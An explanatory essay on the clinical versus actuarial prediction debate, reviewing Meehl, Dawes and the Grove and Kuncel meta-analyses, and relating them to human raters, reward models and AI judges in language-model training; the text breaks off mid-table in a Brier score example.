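# Clinical versus actuarial prediction, and the case for replacing human raters with models

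## What are clinical judgment, actuarial rules, reward models and AI judges?

Clinical versus actuarial prediction is a long-running debate in psychology about how best to make a forecast from information about a case. Clinical prediction relies on an expert who weighs the facts in their head, while actuarial prediction uses a fixed rule, often just a table or a short sum. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the debate its lasting form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and researchers have compared the two methods ever since. The debate now also applies to artificial intelligence, because companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have relied on people to judge which outputs are good and increasingly give that work to other models.

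### Meehl's question

In the 1940s many psychologists doubted that statistics could help predict a single case. Gordon Allport, quoted in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. He thought that the delinquent either will or won't, and that someone who knew all the causes at work in his life could say which. The statistician Bradford Hill answered this kind of objection by arguing that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience is no guide either, because it comes from other patients.

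Meehl ended up closer to Hill, but he asked a narrower question than whether people are unique. He asked whether the expert or the table comes closer to the truth over many cases, when a prediction has only a few possible outcomes and the available information is fixed. Examples include whether an applicant will do well in law school, whether a prisoner will offend again if the board releases him, and whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide outside hospital. Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

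Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, stress that "clinical" and "statistical" refer to two ways of combining data, regardless of its source or who collects it. An interviewer's impressions can go into a formula, and an expert can combine test scores by judgment. For example, a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy had 30 items, some of them highly subjective. One asked whether the patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". A psychiatrist had to judge that item, and the scale then added it to the others.

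Collecting information and combining it are not always clearly separate, as Dawes and his co-authors concede. For example, a doctor may record an overall impression of a patient, which the formula then uses as one number among others. Forming that impression could count as collecting a fact or as already doing some of the combining.

### Clinical, mechanical and actuarial

Clinical judgment means that a person combines the information about a case in their head, without a fixed procedure. The term isn't limited to medicine; a loan officer who reads a file and forms a view is also judging clinically. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, write that the judge reaches the conclusion "(somehow)". The word is deliberately vague because nobody, including the judge, can fully write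 down the steps.

A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure that always produces the same prediction from the same information, no matter who applies it. Grove and Meehl count any equation, simple tally, table or computer program that meets this condition. An actuarial, or statistical, rule is a mechanical rule based on recorded links between information and outcomes. Many mechanical rules are not actuarial. Recht's example is eligibility for a tax credit, which officials decide by applying the same income and expense thresholds to everyone, without relying on a record of how past applicants turned out.

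A parole study from 1928 has both a mechanical and an actuarial part. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the scores. The adding up is the mechanical part, and the record of which men later committed another crime is the actuarial part. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, one committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. A parole board can work out a new prisoner's score and use this record to look up how men with similar scores fared.

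Using a computer does not make a judgment actuarial, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in their 1989 *Science* article, *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*. Suppose a clinician always reports "dependency traits" when a patient gives a certain answer on a personality test. A programmer can make a computer print the same words whenever the answer appears. The program is mechanical, but it only automates clinical judgment. To make it actuarial, someone would have to establish from records that patients who give that answer tend to be dependent.

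### Criterion, validity and reliability

A person can apply an actuarial rule by hand, without a computer. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes an example from a study by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin that Meehl later reviewed. In 1939 a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the college grades of 162 new students by putting two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude test score, into an equation. One of five counsellors also predicted each student's grades. The counsellors, four of whom held doctorates, had the same two numbers plus further test results, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and an interview.

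The criterion is the outcome or fact used to check a prediction, here the student's grades at the end of the first quarter. Validity is how closely predictions follow the criterion. Researchers usually give it as a correlation, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the predictions line up perfectly. For the men, validity was .35 for the counsellors and .45 for the equation; for the women, it was .69 and .70. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in grades that the predictions account for, so for the men the counsellors accounted for only about 12% and the equation about 20%.

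Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on the same case. If Sarbin had shown a counsellor the same file twice, a month apart, the two predictions might well have differed. The clerk using the equation would have produced the same prediction both times, barring an arithmetic error. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity, since a rule that ranked students alphabetically would be perfectly reliable and have no validity. But poor reliability does limit validity, because verdicts that change from one reading to the next can't follow the criterion closely.

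### What makes a comparison fair

Meehl's two main conditions for a fair comparison were that the expert and the rule have the same information and that the rule be tested on new cases.

Sarbin's study broke the first condition by giving the counsellors more information than the rule, which is common in this research. Grove and Meehl collected 136 studies. In most of them the experts had all the rule's information and more, and the rule never had more than the experts. Extra information favours the experts, so it cannot explain why they only tie or lose. When the experts win, the result is harder to interpret. Dawes and his co-authors cite a study in which an intensive-care doctor predicted better than a standard scoring system. The doctor had examined the patients, so the advantage may have come from something seen at the bedside rather than a better way of weighing the information. A formula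 given the same data might have done as well or better.

The second condition guards against overfitting, in which a formula picks up chance patterns in the cases used to build it. If an equation with *k* predictors is fitted to *n* cases, it will on average appear to explain *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variation even if every predictor is worthless. With ten predictors and 51 cases that comes to 20%, as much as Sarbin's equation explained for the men. Chance patterns don't carry over to new cases. Meehl reviewed one study in which an index correlated .62 with the outcome in the cases used to build it and .52 in 47 new ones. Sarbin met this condition because his equation came from an earlier group of students. Researchers can also reduce overfitting by using a very large sample, or by giving every factor the same weight in advance, as Burgess did, so that there are no weights to overfit.

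Grove and Meehl add that the expert and the rule must predict the same cases. Otherwise, an expert who may answer "doubtful" can skip the hard ones and look more accurate than a rule that has to answer every time.

### How human ratings train a model

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Human ratings usually come next, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes the steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

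Raters are people who score or compare AI outputs. In a comparison, a rater sees a request and two answers, and says which answer is better. Some developers also ask how strongly the rater prefers it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale in early work, and the even number of points left no option for a tie. In training, though, developers commonly keep only which answer won. The winning answer may still be wrong or poor, because it only has to be better than the other one.

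Developers next use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes in any answer and returns a single number. It is usually a language model itself, adapted to output a score instead of text. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the common way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking things from the results of pairwise contests. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the formula is:

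probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The predicted chance that the rater picks A is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters. The language model produces several answers to each of a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. This process repeats many times and aims for the highest average score across all the requests. No person needs to look at the answers during training.

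### AI judges, rubrics and verifiable rewards

Developers can also skip the separate reward model, or the raters, by using an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs. They may simply ask it to pick the better of two answers, or they may also give it principles to apply. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model received a request, two answers and principles from a written list, and chose between the answers. Its choices then served as training data in place of a human rater's. Developers use AI judges even more in evaluation, where they want to compare finished models on many tasks and human grading would take too long.

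A rubric makes the instruction more specific by giving the judge a written list of criteria, often with points, for grading an output. Lambert reprints one with ten criteria for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. A clerk could check by counting that the answer names exactly five distinct artefacts, but not that it conveys a sense of intrigue, which is another of the criteria. In *RubricArmor* (2026), an AI judge marks each criterion pass or fail, and the reward is the share passed, so an answer that meets eight of ten criteria gets 0.8. Burgess used the same kind of arithmetic on his prisoners. Other rubrics give more points to essential criteria and take points off for common mistakes. Developers often have a language model write a new rubric for each request.

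Some tasks need no judge because the result can be checked directly. A training signal from such a check is called a verifiable reward. For example, a program can be run against unit tests (small automatic checks of whether code does what it should), and the answer to a maths problem can be compared with the known solution. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that this works only for tasks with a clear ground truth. Much of what people ask chatbots for, such as a condolence letter, has none, so ratings and rubrics remain in use.

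### Why the old finding looks relevant

The psychologists' main result is that rules have nearly always matched or beaten experts at the kind of prediction Meehl described. This should interest anyone who pays for human ratings. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. A fairly small contract with a data supplier costs about $500,000 and might deliver over six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard much of the early batches. Developers who need comparisons of their newest model's answers have to plan around that schedule.

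Raters are also inconsistent. Their preferences can drift over a long series of comparisons, and the way an interface displays the options can influence their choices. A reward model gives the same text the same score each time. AI judges can be less consistent, but Lambert's rule of thumb is still that AI preferences are much less noisy than human ones and much more biased. Psychologists would call this noise low reliability, one of the faults that a mechanical rule removes.

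Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count a tie between expert and rule in the rule's favor, since the rule was generally cheaper to use. By the same reasoning, a model that only matched human raters would be preferable to them.

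## Do statistical rules predict better than experts?

Statistical rules almost always predict at least as well as experts. In nearly half of the comparisons, the two are about equally accurate. Experts have been clearly more accurate in only a small share of the studies, and nobody has found much that those studies have in common.

### The first comparisons

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is Burgess's 1928 parole study, which scored each prisoner by adding up 21 facts about him. Prison psychiatrists had also predicted whether a man would keep or violate his parole, though they could call a case doubtful instead. In Meehl's account, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces, the study had two psychiatrists and 1,000 men. Recht gives the same figures for the psychiatrists but different ones for the score.

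| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score, Meehl's figures | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess's score, Recht's figures | 86% | 51% |

Recht's figures use ten favourable facts as the cutoff for predicting success, and Meehl's probably use a lower one. A higher cutoff makes predictions of success more reliable, but it also means predicting failure for more men who would have behaved well. With either cutoff, neither psychiatrist beat the score on both counts. The score also had to classify every man, while the psychiatrists set aside doubtful cases, and Burgess's report doesn't make clear how many.

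Burgess checked his score on men whose outcomes he already had, an advantage that a modern researcher would avoid. With 21 facts and 1,000 men, though, chance fit would come to about 2% at most. Grove and Meehl, who say there were actually 3,000 men and three psychiatrists, consider the problem negligible.

Meehl's 1954 book covered between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strict one was about what to include. In all but one, the statistical rule did about as well as the clinician or better. McNemar pointed out in 1955 that the test statistics in the exception were inflated, and Grove and Meehl say it should have counted as a tie. By 1957 Meehl had counted 27 studies, of which 17 favored the statistical method, 10 were ties and none favored the clinician.

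Meehl was more cautious about this record than some of his followers. Almost all the studies in his book predicted success in training or school, reoffending, or recovery from a major mental illness, and he did not think that justified a sweeping generalisation. Some researchers had tested their equations on the same cases they used to fit them, which makes a rule look more accurate than it is, while others had chosen the weights by judgment, which puts the rule at a disadvantage. Researchers often gave very little information about the clinicians, one of whom Meehl called "an otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician".

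One of the most lopsided early results came from Wittman's 1941 scale for electroshock patients. Wittman compared the scale with the forecasts that psychiatric staff made at a conference before treatment began. There were 343 patients and five possible outcomes, from full remission to no improvement. A staff meeting also decided how each patient had turned out, so the psychiatrists were partly judging their own forecasts. Even so, the scale placed about 81% of the patients correctly and the psychiatrists about 45%, based on totals calculated from the figures that Grove and Meehl reprint.

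### What 136 studies add up to

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, replaced this kind of tallying with a meta-analysis, which puts the results of many studies on one scale and pools them. They searched for studies in English from the 1920s onwards that predicted something about human health or behaviour and reported the accuracy of at least one human judge and at least one mechanical rule. They found 136 studies, with 617 separate comparisons. The judges ranged from people new to the task to medical subspecialists. Some rules were as simple as a cut-off on a single test score.

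Grove and Meehl report that the team excluded studies in which the expert and the rule made predictions about different people, and studies in which each side had some information that the other lacked. The team also had to exclude studies that reported only that the two methods "did not differ significantly", because without the accuracy of each method there was no number to pool. This last exclusion probably removed some ties.

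Some studies report accuracy as a percentage of correct predictions (a hit rate) and others as a correlation, so the team converted everything to a common scale. On this scale, zero means that expert and rule were equally accurate, and a positive number favours the rule. If a study had several comparisons, the team used the median. A study counted as a win for one side if the difference was at least 0.1, and as a tie otherwise.

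An effect of 0.1 corresponds to a hit rate of 60% for the rule against 50% for the expert, or a correlation of .57 against .50. The conversion stretches differences near the ends of the range, so 95% against 90% also comes to roughly 0.1. For Sarbin's students, the difference is about 0.12 for the men, a win for the equation, and 0.02 for the women, a tie. If those were the study's only two comparisons, the median would be about 0.07 and the study would count as a tie. Recht gives the threshold as five percentage points, which makes most of the rule's wins sound smaller than they were.

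By this measure, the rule did better in 63 studies, the two tied in 65, and the expert did better in 8. (Grove and Meehl's 1996 preview of the results had 64, 64 and 8.) Across the versions of the analysis that Grove and colleagues ran, the rule was well ahead in 33% to 47% of studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. Even with the lowest figure for the rule and the highest for the expert, the rule was well ahead about twice as often. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than the experts'.

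This result is unlikely to be luck. If neither method were better, the 71 studies with a clear winner should have split roughly evenly. Instead, 63 favored the same method, which is like getting 63 heads in 71 coin tosses.

The team had hoped to find areas in which experts do better, but the eight exceptions were disappointing because they came from different fields and different kinds of judges. Grove and Meehl attributed the exceptions to chance, helped by the extra information that experts usually had. This is plausible but hard to prove with eight cases. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that anyone who already believed experts have special strengths could read the same eight as real exceptions.

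Experience and professional training made little difference to how well experts did against the statistical rule. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. This suggests that they had trouble giving the interview its proper weight alongside the other information, not that interviews are worthless.

For anyone choosing between a rule and a clinician, the ties matter as much as the wins. Grove and Meehl count ties in the rule's favor because it costs less, and Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But they also give an example in which a tie would favor the clinician. In the 1990s, a commercial computer report on a patient's personality test cost about $30, while a clinician earning $30 an hour usually needed 10 to 40 minutes to interpret the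 same test, at a cost of $5 to $20.

### Mental health, hiring and admissions

Two later reviews covered narrower fields. One, published by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, compared mental health practitioners only with statistical rules. In its 48 most rigorous comparisons, the statistical predictions were 13% more accurate. According to Recht, 52% of these comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician. Clinicians did slightly better here than in the larger review, but that 10% is only about five comparisons.

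Hiring and admissions are a harder test for the rule, because the experts often know the job and the organisation well. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. The experts always had all the information used in the rule, and in many cases they had more. The numbers below are average correlations with the criterion.

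| Criterion | Rule | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| College or university grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results, such as finishing a degree | .47 | .46 |

Statistical rules predicted job performance much better than experts did, using much the same files. The rules accounted for about 19% of the variation in performance and the experts for about 8%, based on the squared correlations. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires three applicants in ten and combines test and interview results by judgment loses about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that those results could have delivered.

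These averages favor the rules in one respect, because Kuncel and colleagues assumed that an employer would keep refining the weights as more data came in. Several studies used equations fitted to small groups, in two cases only 30 or 35 people. Kuncel and colleagues also estimated how well the equations would predict if they were fitted once and then applied to new applicants. On that stricter estimate, the rules' lead disappeared for two of the five criteria, though the experts didn't do better than the rules on any.

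Before any such correction, the experts beat the rule in only one of the 25 samples. In that study, from 1964, faculty ratings correlated .74 with the academic success of 38 students, against .54 for the formula. With so few students, the difference could be due to chance.

### Were the experts any good?

Some of these studies didn't test real experts, which is a fair criticism. In a study by Melton that Meehl reviewed, the counsellors were graduate students. Fourteen of them predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students, each after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than an equation with two predictors. The other three were more accurate, but by margins too small to rule out chance.

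Other studies tested people with better credentials. In 1936 Henry Chauncey, later president of the Educational Testing Service, had three members of the Harvard dean's office predict the grades of 100 new students, and compared their predictions with those of an equation that used two scores. The staff had the same two scores, plus letters of recommendation, a list of activities and a statement from the student. All four sets of predictions correlated with grades in the .60s, and the equation ranked second of the four. In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which Dawes and colleagues describe, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall rating was almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings was modestly related to survival.

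Chauncey's result raises the question of whether the rule should have to beat the best expert instead of the average one. Meehl doubted that this would change the score much, and he saw a problem with choosing the best expert after seeing the results. If several equally good forecasters each make 100 predictions, one will come out on top by luck. Researchers would have to test the same people again on new cases to show that the top forecaster is really better. Grove and Meehl add that if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, a clinician with no record of past predictions has little reason to assume they are one of those few.

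Robert Holt, a psychologist who defended clinical prediction for decades, complained that clinicians in the early reviews had to predict an outcome they had never studied from data somebody else had picked. He thought no good clinician would accept such a task. A fair test, in his view, would compare the formula with an expert who had first worked out what success in a particular job required, then chosen and tried out suitable measures.

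Holt was right that many early studies were like this. The hiring studies partly answer his objection, because their experts knew the jobs and had often watched the applicants in exercises built for the purpose, yet they still combined the evidence less accurately than the rules did. Meehl was also happy to leave experts much of the work Holt wanted to give them, such as deciding what to measure and how. That work improves the information, which the rule can then use too.

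### Artificial tasks and missing interviews

Some of the comparisons do seem artificial. In 1976 Libby gave bank loan officers financial figures for 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They got 74% right, against 82% for statistical methods from earlier research. But loan officers never work with a set of applications in which exactly half the firms will fail, and they would normally be able to telephone the firm.

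The Pennsylvania parole board offers a better test because the decisions were real. Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers met 1,035 prisoners, read the reports on them and rated their prospects. The board made final decisions in 743 cases and granted parole in 85% of them. It followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one case. A year later, it regarded about a quarter of the parolees as failures. According to Dawes and colleagues, none of the interviewers' ratings predicted these outcomes, and the highest correlation was .06. A model based on three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions, and rule-breaking during the last year in prison) had a correlation of .22.

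The rule did better, but a correlation of .22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation, so neither the rule nor the interviewers predicted parole outcomes well. The follow-up also covered only released men, most of whom the interviewers had approved. If the interviewers were good at identifying the worst risks, those men stayed in prison and the follow-up could not measure that skill. But parole was granted in 85% of cases, so there weren't many such men. The interviewers' ratings did have some value in predicting how serious new crimes would be. Among parolees convicted of new offences, the rating of how violent a man might be correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime, though whether he had ever used heroin correlated .45.

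In some comparisons the expert never met the person, but the evidence suggests that an interview would not have helped. Sarbin's counsellors and Melton's both held interviews without visibly improving their predictions, and the large meta-analysis found that clinicians did worse relative to statistical rules when they had interview data. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that assessors may pay too much attention to a candidate's personality or manner when it has no bearing on later performance.

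A related worry is that a rule will miss people whose strengths don't show up in their scores. Robyn Dawes, who sat on the psychology admissions committee at the University of Oregon, tested this. He had found that a cut-off on grades and test scores could have screened out 55% of the applicants the committee considered and later rejected, without excluding anyone it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that he was applying the cut-off, but secretly sent them any applicant below it who seemed to have a special strength. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength and better scores.

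This shows that the cut-off agreed with the committee, but it leaves open whether the committee was right, because nobody admitted the low scorers to find out how they would have done.

### Poor criteria

Some of the outcomes in these studies are poor measures of what people care about. Supervisors' ratings are a rough guide to job performance, and first-year grades are a rough guide to what students have learned. How much this matters depends on how the measure is flawed.

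Random error in the criterion shrinks the rule's and the experts' correlations with it in the same proportion, so it makes the gap between them look smaller and doesn't favour the rule. Kuncel and colleagues give an example with a criterion whose reliability is .60. Correlations of .25 and .30 with that criterion would become .32 and .39 if it were measured without error.

A biased criterion is a more serious problem. It can favour the experts, as in Wittman's study, where hospital staff judged the results of the treatment they had made forecasts about. It can also favour the rule. Parole boards, for example, learn of only a small minority of the offences that people on parole commit. If the police watch men with long records more closely, they will catch more of them, and a rule that counts previous convictions will get credit for predicting who offends when it is partly predicting who gets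 caught. An interviewer who correctly predicted that a man would stop offending, or would offend without being caught, gets no such credit. More studies of the same kind would not fix this, because they would have the same bias.

### Rules that have moved

A clinic or employer that wants to use a rule often has to take one developed elsewhere, and practitioners object that it may not suit their own patients or applicants. Grove and Meehl reply that if a formula has been 20% more accurate than clinicians in several other places, it will still be more accurate after losing 10% in the new setting, unless the local clinicians are unusually good. They add that new staff also bring habits formed on other patients under other supervisors, and that few people ask whether those habits still work.

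Kuncel and colleagues answer a similar objection, that jobs change over time. Researchers who described managers' work in the 1950s listed much the same duties as later researchers did, and a formula's accuracy holds up well unless a factor that used to help starts to hurt.

Both replies assume that the new cases broadly resemble the old ones. This is reasonable for psychiatric outpatients in two cities, or managers in two decades, but Grove and Meehl still recommend checking it by having a trainee or clerk count the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred local cases.

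### The medical exceptions

Medicine has produced some of the clearest wins for experts. Besides the intensive-care doctor who outpredicted the APACHE-II scoring system, Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which doctors diagnosed patients more accurately than a formula based on Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In both cases the doctors had seen the patients. But the next version of the scoring system, APACHE-III, predicted which patients would survive to leave hospital better than doctors did.

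Even if the doctors predicted better only because they had more information, a hospital still has to choose between its doctors and the scoring system it has now. If the doctors can see things that no one has entered in the system, they may be the better choice until someone improves it.

Rules for diagnosis also have a weaker record than the psychologists' totals suggest. Fairly few studies have compared them with doctors' own judgment, and in those the rules have rarely done better. Usually one method catches more cases of the disease but also sends more healthy people for further tests. The doctor and the rule may be equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones but use different thresholds. Which is preferable then depends on how bad it is to miss the disease compared with investigating a healthy person, and a count of correct predictions doesn't measure that.

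### Newer tests

Courts in the United States now use commercial software to do what Burgess's score did. One such program, COMPAS, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and can draw on 137 pieces of information. Dressel and Farid (abstract reprinted in Bownds, 2018) found that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. A simple linear formula using only two pieces of information did nearly as well as COMPAS.

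In Grove and colleagues' terms this is a tie, which fits the usual pattern but weakens the case for buying the software. Low cost is a good reason to prefer a two-factor formula that a clerk could apply by hand to human judgment, but a weak reason to prefer a proprietary product with 137 inputs. The result also shows that a procedure isn't accurate just because it is mechanical or uses a lot of data, so a buyer still has to test the particular rule.

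Recht (2025) thinks that 70 years of studies have supported Meehl and that few results in social science are as solid. Meehl's rules needed someone to turn each case into numbers or ticked boxes first, and he noted in 1986 that computers could still barely recognise printed characters. Recht points out that language models can now process a patient's electronic record, including doctors' prose notes. This removes some of the information advantage experts had in most of the older studies. The three large reviews can't show how much difference this makes because they all predate such models.

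## Why do the rules win?

The experts in most of these studies had enough facts but seem to have combined them poorly. People give different answers to the same case, weight information badly and rely on cues that predict nothing, and they seldom learn how their predictions turned out. Even an expert without these faults would struggle to beat a good rule, for a mathematical reason.

### What the pathologists saw

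Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease separates observing the facts from combining them. Pathologists rated nine features of each patient's biopsy slide, then the overall severity of the disease. Doctors could not yet treat this cancer, and all 193 patients died. If the overall ratings were any good, the patients with the worst ratings should have died soonest. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reports that the correlations between the overall ratings and survival time were all virtually zero, and that some ran in the wrong direction.

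Einhorn's formula predicted survival modestly from the pathologists' nine scores, so the pathologists had recorded things that mattered, but their overall ratings lost that information. They could also see details on the slides that none of the scores captured, yet the formula, which used only the scores, still predicted survival better.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because Einhorn fitted the formula to survival times but asked the pathologists about severity. A pathologist might call a case severe without meaning that the patient would die soon. Still, a severity rating for a fatal disease seems of little use if it is unrelated to how long patients live.

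Dawes concluded that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. They know what to look for and whether more of it is a good or a bad sign. He compared this to chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones are worth considering.

### Inconsistency and bad weights

Judges lose some of the information because they are inconsistent. Boredom, fatigue or the previous case can change a verdict, and the loss is easy to calculate if the changes are random. Suppose an interviewer rates the same applicants twice, having forgotten her first ratings, and the two sets correlate .64. The correlation between her ratings and job performance is then the correlation her steady opinion would have, multiplied by the square root of .64, which is .80. If her steady opinion would correlate .50 with performance, her actual ratings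 will correlate only .40, and will explain 16% of the variation in performance instead of 25%.

Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, though. It lowers a judge's validity, but it would reduce a good judge's validity to zero only if the ratings were almost pure noise. Unless Einhorn's pathologists were that inconsistent, they must also have been giving the features the wrong weights.

Dawes uses two applicants to graduate school to show how hard it is to weigh test scores against grades. One has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that a high score can make up for lower grades, but they would still have to decide by how much. Serious applicants' scores ran from about 500 to 800 and their grades from 3.0 to 4.0, so the first applicant's lead on the test is 23% of the range and the second's lead in grades is 40%. To prefer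 the first applicant, a judge would have to give the test at least 1.7 times as much weight as grades, with each scaled by its range. Few judges know the ranges, and fewer know how well either number predicts success, but a formula fitted to past students accounts for both.

People also make predictions that are too extreme for the evidence. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give the example of Julie, a graduating student who read fluently at age four. When asked to guess her grade average, most people choose one as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to later grades. If the correlation were .20, the best guess would put Julie's grades only a fifth as many standard deviations above average as her early reading. Meehl saw a similar fault in case conferences, where clinicians discussed the individual patient and ignored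 how common each outcome was.

Experts often say that they read facts as a pattern, in which one fact changes the meaning of another, rather than adding them up. Researchers have tested this by splitting judges' predictions into three parts: random variation, a part that a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, and a remainder that is consistent but that the sum can't reproduce. Any skill at reading patterns should show up in the remainder. Dawes and colleagues report that this remainder is consistently unrelated to accuracy, and that only the weighted-sum part correlates with the outcome.

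One reason may be that people are bad at finding patterns. *Data integration in legal evaluations* (Faust, 1989) cites research in which people often had difficulty with patterns among just two or three variables. Another reason may be that such patterns matter little for this kind of prediction. After excluding one study that dominated the comparison, Grove and Meehl found that formulas that allow for these patterns had a hit rate only about two percentage points higher than simpler formulas.

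### Cues that predict nothing

Irrelevant information can influence people's judgments. Some signs and symptoms consistently affect experienced physicians' diagnoses even though they have no reliable statistical link to the patient's condition. Kahneman and Klein note that baseball scouts have given too much weight to how a player looks. Even an arbitrary number can change an estimate. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 give much higher estimates of the average price than people who are first asked about $30,000. Kahneman and Klein would expect the difference to be as much as $35,000.

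A formula fitted to enough cases gives a useless fact a weight close to zero. People have no such safeguard, which helps explain Faust's finding that more data doesn't necessarily improve judgment. Extra data can also make experts more confident, because confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, regardless of its quality. Several weak clues that repeat the same information can therefore be very convincing.

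### Seldom finding out

Practice would correct some of these faults if experts could see their mistakes. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them.

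Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. In one study they could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and found a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. A sick baby soon shows obvious symptoms, so a nurse quickly learns whether her suspicion was right.

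Most of the experts in Meehl's debate don't get this kind of feedback. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check their forecasts against clients' lives years later, or record their predictions so that they can't misremember them. Without such feedback, long experience may not make experts accurate, which fits the large meta-analysis's finding that experience made little difference.

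Some feedback is worse than none, because acting on a prediction can make it come true. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Dawes's milder example is a waiter who expects a table to tip poorly, serves it badly and gets a poor tip. Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. If staff on a psychiatric ward expect a patient to become violent and take precautions, and no violence follows, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong.

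People don't always learn from accurate feedback either. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt that he knew each one and could predict how the candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

These conditions also suggest that rules might have a less impressive record if psychologists had tested more people who quickly learn how their judgments turned out. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges and people who select staff. The second group includes many of the occupations that researchers had compared with formulas.

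### Why averages favour the group rate

Recht argues that even an expert with none of these faults, who was perfectly consistent and knew exactly how past cases had turned out, couldn't beat the best rule if she had only the same data. His argument adapts a standard result in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

It starts with a contest in which every case has some recorded data and one of two outcomes, 1 or 0 (recovered or not, say). The two sides agree in advance on a scoring function *S*, which gives the cost of predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, and whoever has the lower average cost wins. Now sort the cases into groups with identical data. Anyone who predicts from the data alone must give everyone in a group the same prediction, because the data contain nothing to tell them apart. If a fraction *q* of the group recovers, the average cost of predicting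 *p* for that group is:

*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

This expression has no terms for individuals. Once the two sides have agreed on a scoring rule, the best *p* depends only on *q*, the outcome rate in the group. The overall score is the average across groups, weighted by their size, so either side does best by choosing the best *p* for each group separately. The obvious way to estimate *q* is from a table of past outcomes.

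A common choice of score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Under it the best prediction is simply the group's rate. Take a group of patients with identical records, 70% of whom recover, and three ways of predicting for them:

| Prediction | What is true of the patients | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for everyone | 70% recover | 0.21 |
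| 0.9 for half, 0.5 for the rest | The halves are random, and 70% of each recover | 0.25 |
| 0.9 for half, 0.5 for the rest | The halves differ, and 90% and 50% recover | 0.17 |

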